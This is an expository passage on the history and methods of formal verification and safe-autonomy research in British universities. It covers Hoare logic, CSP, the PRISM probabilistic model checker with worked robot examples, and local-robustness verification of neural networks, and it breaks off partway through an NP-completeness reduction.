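# Formal verification and safe autonomy research in British computer science departments

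## Verification, safe autonomy and alignment: terms and British background

Formal verification means proving or refuting mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement in logic or mathematics of what the system must or must not do. British computer scientists helped found the subject, and British regulators were among the first to require it, for software in a nuclear reactor and in naval equipment. From about 2005, several university departments began applying the same methods to robots, vehicles and neural networks. That work is part of safe autonomy, which is research on making self-directing machines acceptably safe in a defined setting. Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody specified in advance. It developed over much the same period, mostly elsewhere.

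### A lift that must not move with its doors open

Suppose a lift's controller keeps track of a motor, running or stopped, and a door, open or closed. The specification is one line: the lift never reaches a state in which the motor is running and the door is open. In temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, it reads

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{running} \wedge \textit{open})$$

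where **G** means "at every moment from now on".

The motor can be running or stopped and the door open or closed, which gives four combinations. The specification forbids the motor from running while the door is open. The controller can open or close the door only while the motor is stopped, and can start the motor only while the door is closed. A search that starts with the motor stopped and the door open, and follows every permitted move, reaches only stopped-and-open, stopped-and-closed and running-and-closed. It never reaches the forbidden combination, so the property holds of this model for journeys of any length. A program that does this kind of search is called a model checker. Real systems have vastly more states, and much of the research is on ways to avoid visiting them one at a time.

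Testing the lift for a million journeys would show only that those million went well. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, repeats the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. However, testing has the advantage of exercising the actual lift, including any dust in the door sensor, while the search exercised a model. If the sensor sticks at "closed", the controller will start the motor with the door open, even though the proof is still valid for the model.

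How far engineers can trust a verifier depends on its soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Suppose a tool checks that a lift's motor never runs while the door is open. To save memory, it records which values each variable can take but not which values occur together. It therefore cannot rule out the motor running with the door open, and has to answer "unknown" even when the lift is safe. This tool is sound but incomplete. A tool that checked only the controller's first thousand steps and then reported a proof would be unsound, because a fault might occur at step 1,001. Engineers can often tolerate incompleteness, although it causes false alarms, but an unsound verifier is in effect a testing tool.

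Everything so far concerns verification, which is checking whether the system meets its specification. Validation is checking whether the specification is the right one, and the lift's one-line rule has two problems. It is too weak, because a lift whose motor never starts satisfies it, so the designer has to add a requirement that the lift eventually answers every call. It is also too strict, because British law lets a lift adjust its level at a landing with the doors open, within a specified zone and at a controlled speed. A proof that the lift meets the original rule would reveal neither problem. Jones and Thomas, who lived through much of the history they describe in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), mention numerous machine-checked proofs that fail to capture what the user meant to establish.

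A specification can be useful without being complete. The software writer Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, distinguishes full verification, which covers the whole specification, from partial verification, which covers a chosen part of it. Even customers who are unsure what they want know that the program should not crash or lose their data, and a developer can prove early on that it does neither.

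### What alignment asks instead

Wayne also gives the example of software that must distinguish parks from birds, a kind of problem that a lift engineer never faces. A person would get the idea from a few pictures, but the pictures are only instances, and nobody has a formula for the distinction itself.

That difficulty arises in nearly everything done by a general-purpose model, meaning a learned system, such as a large language model, that people use for many tasks not fixed in advance. When a tenant asks such a model for a letter to a landlord, no document defines a good letter or lists what the model may do with the bank details it comes across while writing it. Developers use examples, ratings and guidance in ordinary language to train the model's behaviour. Alignment researchers ask whether that behaviour is what people intended, especially in cases unlike the examples. In verification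 terms, much of this is validation without a finished specification to validate. Parts of the intention can be specified as precisely as the rule about the lift, for example "this agent never writes outside this folder", but the intention as a whole has no such specification.

Safe autonomy research concerns systems that are harder to specify than a lift but easier to specify than a language model. A robot inspecting a reactor may contain learned components and meet situations its engineers did not foresee, but they can still say where it will operate and which accidents they want to prevent.

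### From Turing to Oxford

On 24 June 1949 Alan Turing gave a three-page paper, "Checking a large routine", at the conference in Cambridge that inaugurated the EDSAC computer. In it he verified a program that computes the factorial $n!$ by repeated addition (Wiedijk, *A large routine*, 2016). In modern terms, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. The invariant is that when the counter is $r$, the stored result is $r!$. Each pass adds together $r+1$ copies of that result, which gives $(r+1)!$, and raises the counter by one, so the invariant still holds. When the counter reaches $n$, the result must be $n!$. Turing also showed that the program stops, using a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall for ever. For this program, $n-r$ is one such quantity.

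Turing's paper had little effect. The physicist Douglas Hartree objected to Turing's calling the argument inductive, and the printed text had several transcription errors, which F. L. Morris and Cliff Jones corrected only in 1984, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. The American Robert Floyd rediscovered similar ideas in 1967. Tony Hoare developed them further in 1969 (Bowen, 2025).

Hoare was then at Queen's University Belfast. His logic works with triples, written $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$: if $P$ holds before the program fragment $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ holds afterwards. For the lift,

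$$\{\textit{door} = \textit{closed}\}\;\; \textit{motor} := \textit{running} \;\;\{\neg(\textit{motor} = \textit{running} \wedge \textit{door} = \textit{open})\}$$

is a true triple, and it stops being provable if one deletes the condition on the left. The rule for loops carries Turing's idea:

$$\text{from } \{I \wedge b\}\,C\,\{I\} \;\text{ infer }\; \{I\}\,\textbf{while } b \textbf{ do } C\,\{I \wedge \neg b\}.$$

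If one pass through $C$ preserves the invariant $I$, any number of passes will, so a proof about a single pass is enough to cover unbounded behaviour. Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* that the 1969 article treated a small class of programs with loops, and that Hoare extended the approach in 1971 to local variables and recursive procedures. Thirty years on, programmers were widely using the assertions in curly brackets, though mostly for testing and debugging rather than for proof (Bowen, 2026).

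Proofs about programs are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them. Robin Milner, working at Stanford around 1972 and then at Edinburgh, had a machine check the steps while a person directed the strategy. *Isabelle: The Next 700 Theorem Provers* presents this as a compromise between fully automatic proof, which seemed impossibly difficult, and single-step proof checking, which seemed impossibly tedious. Milner's system, Edinburgh LCF, came with its own programming language, ML, in which users could automate as much of the work as they liked. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) describes how LCF prevented their programs from producing invalid theorems. Theorems have their own data type, whose starting values are axioms and whose only operations are rules of inference. A user's program can search for a proof in any way, but it can create a theorem only through these axioms and rules. Soundness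 therefore rests on a small kernel of code. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) names that kernel as the foundation of Isabelle, the prover that Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge.

Milner's other subject at Edinburgh was concurrency, where several processes run at once and the order of events is not fixed. Hoare's triples describe what holds when a program finishes, and a lift controller is not supposed to finish. Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (1980) and Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes, or CSP (the book appeared in 1985), describe processes by the events in which they take part. Hoare had moved to Oxford in 1977 to lead the Programming Research Group. In CSP the lift's controller is

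$$\textit{CTRL} = (\textit{open} \rightarrow \textit{close} \rightarrow \textit{CTRL}) \;\square\; (\textit{start} \rightarrow \textit{stop} \rightarrow \textit{CTRL}),$$

where the square marks a choice. Door and motor run alongside and must agree with the controller on each event. After *open* the controller offers only *close*, so no sequence of events can put a *start* between the two. Oxford later built a tool, FDR, that checks such claims automatically.

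The Z notation, which grew out of work by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial at Oxford, suits systems that store a lot of data. A Z specification of the lift would declare the two variables, state the invariant once, and describe each operation by relating the values after it to the values before. Z's main trial was on CICS, IBM's transaction-processing product, which had well over half a million lines of code by 1988. Oxford and IBM's laboratory at Hursley worked on it together until 1993 and won a Queen's Award in 1992. When some of the participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Thomas report that Jones and Steve King of Oxford, who had both worked on the project, thought this was because Z's supporters had moved to other jobs and managers less friendly to Z had taken over the choice of methods.

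### The customers, and Hoare's second thoughts

Customers with safety-critical systems were more persistent. Westinghouse had written the roughly 100,000 lines of protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor without a formal specification, but the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate decided that the software needed formal verification. According to Jones and Thomas, between 1989 and 1993 a team that grew to more than 80 people translated the English design documents into mathematics by hand and compared the result with the code. The work cost £7 million, and in its own review, the operator attributed much of that to the translation.

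In May 1989 the Ministry of Defence drafted a standard, 00-55, that required formal specification and verification of all safety-critical software in defence equipment. Several companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, but the ministry issued it in 1991 and imposed it on SHOLIS, a system that supports helicopter landings on naval ships.

In aviation, the Bath company Praxis built an information system for the controllers of London's five airports. It wrote a formal specification while still bidding for the job, which led to over 100 requests for clarification. The finished system failed so rarely that the air traffic service had to ask Praxis to retrain its staff in restarting it. This account comes from Thomas, who co-founded Praxis and may favour the company. Two outside researchers who studied the code were more cautious, concluding with many reservations that formal methods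 can contribute to very reliable software. Before a later contract, someone at the air traffic service worried that a regulator who had once been shown proofs might always want them.

Formal methods reached railways through France, where Abrial developed the ideas behind Z into the B method and engineers used it for the software of Paris Metro line 14.

These customers shaped what the field meant by safety. Each had an identifiable hazard, a clearly bounded piece of equipment, and an official or buyer to satisfy before the equipment went into service. The evidence is now usually presented to a regulator in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

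Most software had no such customer, and by the mid-1990s it was working fairly well anyway. Hoare conceded this at a workshop in Oslo in September 1995. In *Unification of Theories*, Hoare (1995) recalled that ten years earlier, researchers in formal methods had expected programmers to welcome their help as programs grew large and critical, and he counted himself the most mistaken among them. Programs had since grown well beyond what the methods could comfortably handle, yet "the world just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" that the research was meant to solve. He attributed nearly all the failures that had occurred to poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

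Hoare gave the evidence the following March. Software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie could reliably attribute to dependence on computers, and most of those ten came from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code that engineers changed thousands of times a year. Hoare credited this reliability to design reviews, well-planned tests, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Formal methods played a small direct part, though Hoare thought their concepts had improved everyone's practice. He later wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had been "spectacularly wrong" to expect testing to fail as programs grew, and that he had come to think it succeeded because it tested the programmer.

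A count of deaths leaves out financial losses and security failures. The remark is also partly out of date, because Facebook and Amazon have since put verification tools into everyday use. Peter O'Hearn, who led the work at Facebook, attributed this to better tools and better-educated engineers when he spoke to Jones. The point about requirements holds up better. A proof would not have prevented failures of that kind, because the specification was wrong, and general-purpose models lack a specification.

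### Who worked where from about 2005

The later research clustered in a handful of departments, and a few researchers' moves explain much of where it is done. Marta Kwiatkowska took a large part of the work on probabilistic verification from Birmingham to Oxford in 2007. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Clare Dixon, who verify the decisions of autonomous systems, left Liverpool for Manchester around 2020. Jim Woodcock, who had systematised the logic of Z during the IBM project, took the Oxford tradition to Kent and then to York.

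| Department | Some of the people | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Marta Kwiatkowska (to 2007), David Parker | Probabilistic model checking, with the tool PRISM |
| Oxford | Marta Kwiatkowska (from 2007), Daniel Kroening, Alessandro Abate | Probabilistic systems, software, neural networks, learned controllers |
| Liverpool | Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Clare Dixon (to about 2020), Xiaowei Huang | Decisions of autonomous systems; testing and verification of neural networks |
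| Manchester | Fisher, Dennis and Dixon (from about 2020), Lucas Cordeiro | Robots for hazardous places; software verification |
| Imperial | Alessio Lomuscio | Systems of many agents; neural networks |
| Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt | Ekaterina Komendantskaya (Heriot-Watt) | Proof and programming languages; specifications for neural networks; a joint robotics centre |
| York | John McDermid, Tim Kelly, Ana Cavalcanti, Radu Calinescu | Safety engineering and safety cases; modelling languages for robots |
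| Bristol | Kerstin Eder | Testing and verification of robots, with the Bristol Robotics Laboratory |
| City | Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Robin Bloomfield | Statistical evidence for claims of very high reliability |

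## Probabilistic model checking

A model checker for the lift gives a yes-or-no result, because every move in its model is either possible or impossible. That result is nearly useless for a robot in a busy corridor, where a collision is almost always possible and the engineer wants to know how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each move, so the result is a probability or an expected value, such as the average time a task takes. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when researchers were trying to prove the correctness of randomised algorithms, which make random choices as they run. The main British contribution came later and was a tool that people outside the field could use.

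### A robot at a doorway

Suppose a robot drives fast at a doorway. With probability 0.9 it gets through, with probability 0.08 it stops short and must try again, and with probability 0.02 it hits the frame. These numbers define a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states $S$, a starting state, and a matrix $P$ in which $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1. The robot's three states are at the door, through, and collided, and once it reaches either of the last two it stays there. In a Markov chain the next step depends only on the present state, so if the robot makes a fifth attempt, its probability of hitting the frame is still 0.02.

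Let $x$ be the probability that a robot at the door eventually collides. Either it collides on this attempt, or it ends up back at the door and faces the same risk again:

$$x = 0.02 + 0.08x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.02}{0.92} \approx 0.0217.$$

That one equation covers runs of every length. In general, for a set $T$ of target states, each state $s$ has its own unknown:

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T,\\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } T,\\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

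A graph search finds the states on the second line before any arithmetic begins. Without this search, the state "through" would contribute the equation $x = x$, which every number satisfies.

Now give the robot a slower action, which succeeds with probability 0.8, needs a retry with probability 0.195 and collides with probability 0.005. The model becomes a Markov decision process, in which an agent picks an action in each state and chance decides the next state. A rule for picking actions is a strategy. A robot that always goes slowly collides with probability $0.005/0.805 \approx 0.0062$. To find the worst case over all strategies, the equations take a maximum over actions,

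$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a,s')\,x_{s'},$$

where $\delta(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. A minimum gives the best case. Here the maximum is 0.0217, for the robot that always goes fast, and the minimum is 0.0062. Every other strategy falls between them, however elaborate it is.

Engineers write requirements for such models in a probabilistic temporal logic. The usual one is PCTL, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson devised for Markov chains. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Advances and Challenges of Probabilistic Model Checking*, give its grammar, which amounts to

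$$\Phi ::= \textit{true} \mid a \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid \mathrm{P}_{\sim p}[\varphi], \qquad \varphi ::= \mathrm{X}\,\Phi \mid \Phi\,\mathrm{U}^{\le k}\,\Phi \mid \Phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\Phi.$$

The first line describes states and the second describes runs. $\mathrm{X}\,\Phi$ means that $\Phi$ holds at the next step, and $\Phi_1\,\mathrm{U}\,\Phi_2$ means that $\Phi_2$ eventually holds and $\Phi_1$ holds until then. A superscript limits the number of steps. $\mathrm{P}_{\sim p}[\varphi]$ means that the probability of $\varphi$ satisfies the bound $\sim p$, where $\sim$ is $<$, $\le$, $\ge$ or $>$. $\mathrm{F}\,\Phi$ ("eventually $\Phi$") is short for $\textit{true}\,\mathrm{U}\,\Phi$.

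The requirement "collision probability at most 0.01" is then $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}\,\textit{collided}]$. For a Markov decision process, the formula has to hold under every strategy, so the checker compares the maximum probability, 0.0217, with 0.01, and the requirement fails. The designer can remove the fast action, or turn the verification problem into a synthesis problem by having the tool generate a strategy that stays within the limit. One such strategy is always to go slowly. Another is to go slowly at first and fast on any retry, which has a collision probability of $0.005 + 0.195 \times 0.0217 \approx 0.0092$. If a slow attempt takes five seconds and a fast one takes two, the second strategy also takes less time on average than the first.

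All of this assumes that the fast action collides with probability 0.02. Suppose the true probability is 0.03 and the fast action succeeds with probability 0.89.

| Strategy | Average time | Collision probability in the model | True collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2.2 s | 0.0217 | 0.0326 |
| Slow first, then fast | 5.4 s | 0.0092 | 0.0114 |
| Always slow | 6.2 s | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |

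The strategy that passed the check at 0.0092 now breaks the limit. The checker's result is still correct for the model, as it was with the lift's stuck door sensor. An error of 0.01 in a single entry pushed the strategy over the limit, even though the robot uses the fast action on fewer than one crossing in five.

### Value iteration and very large models

A realistic model may have millions of states, with an equation for each. Tools usually solve these equations iteratively. In value iteration, target states start at 1 and all others at 0, and the program repeatedly recomputes the right-hand sides. The successive values for the doorway's maximum are 0, 0.02, 0.0216 and 0.021728, which approach 0.021739. After $k$ rounds, the value is the highest probability of colliding within $k$ attempts.

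Because the values rise from below, a program that stops early understates the risk. If the limit were 0.0217, a program that stopped after two rounds would find 0.0216 and wrongly report that the robot complies, which makes it unsound. In practice, tools stop once successive values barely change, so the error is normally tiny, but a small change does not prove that the answer is close. Version 4.4 of the tool PRISM, released in July 2017 according to the project's news page, therefore added interval iteration. This method also computes a second set of values that falls from above, and it stops when the two sets nearly meet.

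Memory is often the tighter limit. Every component added to a model multiplies the number of states, a problem called state explosion. A building with 30 doors, each open or closed, has $2^{30}$ combinations, just over a billion. If a robot's chance of getting through door 7 depends only on door 7, a table listing that chance for every combination would still need a billion entries, while a decision diagram needs one branching point for whether the door is open and two endings, perhaps 0.9 and 0. Ordinary binary decision diagrams end in true or false, but multi-terminal ones end in numbers, so they can hold a whole transition matrix. Where two branches continue identically, the program stores the continuation only once.

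The saving depends on regularity. A matrix built from a short description of a building is usually regular, but the list of answers, with a different probability for each state, often isn't. *Quantitative analysis with the probabilistic model checker PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2005) describes three ways to do the numerical work. One uses diagrams throughout. Another uses conventional sparse tables, which are typically faster but take more memory. The third, the default, is a hybrid of the two. The paper gives the feasible size as $10^{10}$ states for one class of model and higher for the others.

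Bluetooth device discovery, the process by which two devices find each other before communicating, was a hard test for these structures. The devices hop among 32 radio frequencies in a pseudo-random order and wait for random periods to avoid clashes. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, report that the official specification yielded 32 Markov chains of more than $3\times10^{10}$ states each. Storing one eight-byte number per state in a plain list would take more than 240 gigabytes for each chain. The analysis covered about 17 billion starting configurations and found a worst-case expected discovery time of at most 5.17 seconds. This is an average over the random waits from the least favourable starting configuration, so a pair of devices can still take longer.

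### PRISM and PEPA

Work on PRISM began at Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release followed in 2001. After the team's move to Oxford, Gethin Norman went to Glasgow, while David Parker spent some years back at Birmingham before returning to Oxford. Algorithms for checking probabilistic systems had existed since the mid-1980s, but when PRISM appeared hardly anyone had built software around them. Its makers released it free, with the source code, and kept its language deliberately simple. The doorway takes a few lines:

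```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 at door, 1 through, 2 collided
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.195:(s'=0) + 0.005:(s'=2);
  []     s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` returns 0.0217. A larger model has several modules, and modules that share an action label must take that action together, as processes do in Hoare's CSP.

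At Edinburgh, Jane Hillston had already combined process algebra with probability in PEPA, which she developed in the early 1990s to predict the performance of computer systems. PEPA gives every event a rate. If the rate is $r$, the event happens within time $t$ with probability $1-e^{-rt}$, and the average wait is $1/r$. With rates per minute, the lift controller from CSP might become

$$\textit{CTRL} = (\textit{open},2).(\textit{close},6).\textit{CTRL} \;+\; (\textit{start},1).(\textit{stop},3).\textit{CTRL}.$$

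The plus sign now stands for a race, which *open* wins two times in three. Solving the resulting continuous-time Markov chain shows that the door is open 20 per cent of the time in the long run. CSP can rule out a start with the door open, but it cannot express that percentage. PRISM can import models in a subset of PEPA, and researchers have extended PEPA to biology, including the spread of epidemics.

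PRISM won the 2024 Test-of-Time Tool Award of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. In their award talk, *PRISM*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024) reported over 400 case studies, though the bibliography they cited classed 375 papers as case studies. By 2026 the PRISM bibliography had grown to 973 publications of all kinds. Their subjects include football tactics and exchanges between participants in the US Supreme Court. These are counts of papers, so they measure use by researchers better than use in industry.

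### What the case studies found

Some applications closely match regulators' needs. Many technical standards specify acceptable failure rates, called safety integrity levels, and a probabilistic model checker calculates figures that can be compared with them. In an early example, researchers checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and identified what caused the violations. In another, model checking revealed a flaw in an earlier analysis of a fault-tolerant circuit.

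Herman's protocol, which lets a ring of identical computers settle on one privileged member without outside help, illustrates how far exhaustive search can go. The number of computers is odd, and several may start with a token. At each step, every computer with a token tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it or pass it on, and two tokens that meet cancel out. In a ring of three where all hold tokens, the coins all agree with probability 1/4, which leaves three tokens. Otherwise one token remains. The expected number of steps $e$ before one token remains satisfies $e = 1 + e/4$, which gives 4/3.

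Kwiatkowska and colleagues analysed rings of up to 19 computers, the largest of which has about half a million starting configurations. In each ring, the slowest starting configuration had exactly three tokens. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan had conjectured that this holds for every ring size, but PRISM could not prove it, because each model has a fixed number of computers. A general proof appeared in 2016, more than ten years after the conjecture.

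In robotics, researchers mostly use the tool to generate plans that come with guarantees. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated office in which a robot must visit three rooms without entering a spot where it might block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, so no strategy can succeed with probability above $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The computed strategy reaches that figure by taking a detour around a stretch of corridor where the robot would drift into the forbidden spot one time in five.

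Maximising the probability of success is a poor specification on its own. Once the robot meets a closed door, the full task is impossible, every remaining action has zero probability of success, and the robot stops. Lacerda and colleagues therefore give the planner three aims, in order of priority: maximise the probability of finishing, maximise the amount of the task completed, and minimise the expected time. In the simulated office, the expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 when the robot succeeds and 14.58 when it fails, because a robot that finds doors shut has less to do.

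The same software ran on a real robot that made deliveries in an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, across an area of more than 2,000 square metres with four doors that a person had to hold open. The model had 10,976 states, and the robot could build it, solve it and have instructions ready in under seven seconds, which is fast enough to plan each delivery as it comes up. The paper does not compare predicted with actual success rates for this task.

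*Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks* (Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues, 2022) compares a strategy computed by PRISM with a conventional plan that divided the time equally between sensors. A small underwater vehicle was sent into Loch Ness for 75 minutes to collect data from five sensors. Its position under water was uncertain, and it was not known in advance which sensors held valuable data. The vehicle carried the precomputed strategy as a look-up table of about one gigabyte. Using this strategy, it collected data worth 8,860 points, compared with 5,256 for the conventional plan.

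That was one run of each, which proves little, but 20 simulated repeats averaged 7,939 and 5,527. The simulations used the same kinds of navigation and communication model that the strategy's probabilities came from, so they are better evidence that the planning works than that the probabilities are accurate. The guarantee here covers the expected value of the data, not safety.

### Other agents, hidden states and uncertain numbers

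The doorway model has a single decision-maker, who always knows the robot's state and the exact probability of every risk. Later versions of PRISM relax each of these assumptions.

A robot cannot control a person coming the other way, and modelling her behaviour as random may be badly wrong. A stochastic game treats the robot and the person as players, and each state belongs to one of them. The equations take a maximum in the robot's states and a minimum in the person's, and the solution is the best result the robot can guarantee whatever she does. The team released PRISM-games for such models in 2012. In one example, an intruder tries to remove electronic tags from a warehouse against a defender with barbed wire, cameras and guards. In a game of 1,072 states, the intruder's best strategy succeeds with probability 0.41. Researchers also found flaws in protocols for sharing energy and repaired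 them by changing the participants' incentives.

Treating everyone else as an opponent may make a robot so cautious at a doorway that it never moves. Version 3.0, released in 2020, allows players who act simultaneously and have their own goals. It looks for equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. The resulting guarantee is less pessimistic but weaker, because a real pedestrian may not follow the equilibrium strategy.

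Probabilistic model checking is harder under partial observability. For example, a robot whose camera cannot distinguish a closed glass door from an open one does not know which state it is in. It has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. PRISM has supported partially observable models since 2021, but Budd and colleagues avoided them as highly intractable. They defined the vehicle's underwater positions by which sensors it could communicate with, because it could determine this directly but could only estimate its latitude and longitude.

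The third extension, an interval model, deals with the error in the doorway table by replacing an exact probability with a range. In this example, the fast action's collision probability is between 0.01 and 0.03, the retry probability is still 0.08, and success takes up the rest. The checker then evaluates each strategy at the worst value in the range. "Slow first, then fast" scores 0.0114 and fails, while "always slow" scores 0.0062 and passes. "Always slow" takes 0.8 seconds longer per crossing, but its guarantee holds despite the error. PRISM has included interval models since version 4.8, released in July 2023.

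The range is also realistic. If engineers saw 20 collisions in 1,000 fast attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.012 to 0.031, so a thousand trials would be too few to exclude the value that breaks the limit. Because an interval estimated from data can miss the true probability, the final guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

Interval models can also be too pessimistic. They normally let each state take its own worst value independently, although a wet floor, for example, would affect all the doors together. Much current research is about models with uncertain probabilities. In January 2026, Yannik Schnitzer, Alessandro Abate and Parker published more efficient ways to learn and solve these models by exploiting their division into components. In April, Angel He and Parker extended the approach to games with simultaneous moves. Related work puts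 intervals around the behaviour of policies learned by a neural network.

### State explosion and the source of the probabilities

Over twenty-five years, better data structures have made it possible to check larger models, but model size is still limited. In the simulated office, each extra room adds a door whose condition the model must track, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Lacerda and colleagues tested up to ten rooms. The underwater model, which had five sensors, grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

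One remedy is abstraction. The program groups states together, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability, and splits the groups wherever the bounds are too far apart. Another is to verify components separately. Suppose a sensor gives timely warnings with probability at least 0.99, and a controller avoids collisions with probability at least 0.98 whenever it has such a sensor. Then the two together avoid collisions with probability at least 0.98, and checking this does not require building the combined model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report cases where this worked and a direct check failed. It is hard to find an assumption about the sensor that is both true and strong enough, although algorithms can now learn one in some cases.

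A third remedy is to sample simulated runs instead of searching exhaustively. This works for models of almost any size, but in its basic form it needs a fixed strategy, because a simulator cannot try them all. It is also poorly suited to rare events. Estimating the doorway's 0.0217 to within 0.001, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 80,000 simulated crossings, and estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes vastly more.

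These algorithms cannot check whether the probabilities in a model are right. Lacerda and colleagues' robots learned separate probabilities for different times of day from earlier journeys through the same building. Budd and colleagues took theirs from simulators. A study of pharmacy procedures, described in the 2025 review, converted experts' estimates into rates of human error. Such probabilities can be wrong if a building's routines change, a simulator leaves out a current, or the experts are mistaken.

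The structure of the model can be wrong too. In the doorway equations, earlier attempts have no effect on later ones. If the robot stops short because a wheel is misaligned, the next attempt is more dangerous than the first, and a range from 0.01 to 0.03 may not cover it. An engineer can add a state for the misaligned wheel only if they have thought of that fault.

The review identifies components that use machine learning as a further challenge. Radu Calinescu of York and colleagues have begun to address it by including the uncertainty of a deep-learning perception system in the Markov model. They applied the method to mobile robots and to a system that monitors whether the driver of a partly automated car is paying attention. The method represents the network's mistakes as transition probabilities, which is enough to calculate how often the whole system fails. However, an average error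 rate does not show whether a slight change to a particular image would change the network's decision about it.

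## Verification of neural networks

An image classifier can change its answer when a photograph is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and since 2013 they have found such examples for many kinds of network, including highly accurate ones. Searching for these examples is only a form of testing, whereas a neural network verifier tries to prove that none exists within a stated distance of a given input, or else to produce one.

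### Local robustness

Suppose a network gives an input $x$ a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. Let $c$ be the class it picks for a particular image $x_0$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$, with radius $\varepsilon$, if for every input $x$

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x)\ \text{ for every } j\neq c.$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single value in the image. A common radius for small colour photographs is 2/255, which lets every brightness value move by up to two of its 255 steps. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so up to $5^{3072}$ images can lie within the radius, a number with 2,148 digits. A verifier covers them all by proving that the smallest margin between $f_c$ and any other score is above zero.

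A network can be locally robust and still wrong. One that labels every image "stop sign" is robust at any radius. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably still would after any change within the given radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network trained to be robust at radius 2/255 had an accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. Training for a radius of 8/255 reduced these figures to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

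A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen image, so a new photograph generally needs its own proof. A useful classifier cannot be robust everywhere. If someone gradually morphs a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed limit sign, the label has to change at some point, and the classifier is not robust for images close to that point.

The third omission is any change that looks small to a person but is large in pixel values. Tilting a camera slightly can change most of the pixels by far more than 2/255. Whoever chooses the radius also assumes that every image within it should have the same label. The real requirement is that the network should label images as a person would. As in Wayne's example of parks and birds, this requirement has no formula, so researchers check local robustness instead.

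### Why the problem is NP-complete

Most verifiers focus on networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get $z$, then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. It is "off" when $z$ is negative and "on" otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether that case contains a counterexample. However, a network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ such patterns, more than $10^{90}$.

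Probably no method always avoids this explosion. A team led from Stanford proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT (recounted in Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Nobody knows an algorithm that always does this quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

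To turn the clauses into a network, give it one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The example clause becomes the neuron

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3),$$

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is $y_1 = 1-\sum h$, summed over all clauses, so $y_1$ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. But the inputs might cheat by taking fractional values. Setting all three variables to 1/2, for instance, also makes $h$ zero. A second output prevents this:

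$$y_2=\sum_i\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big).$$

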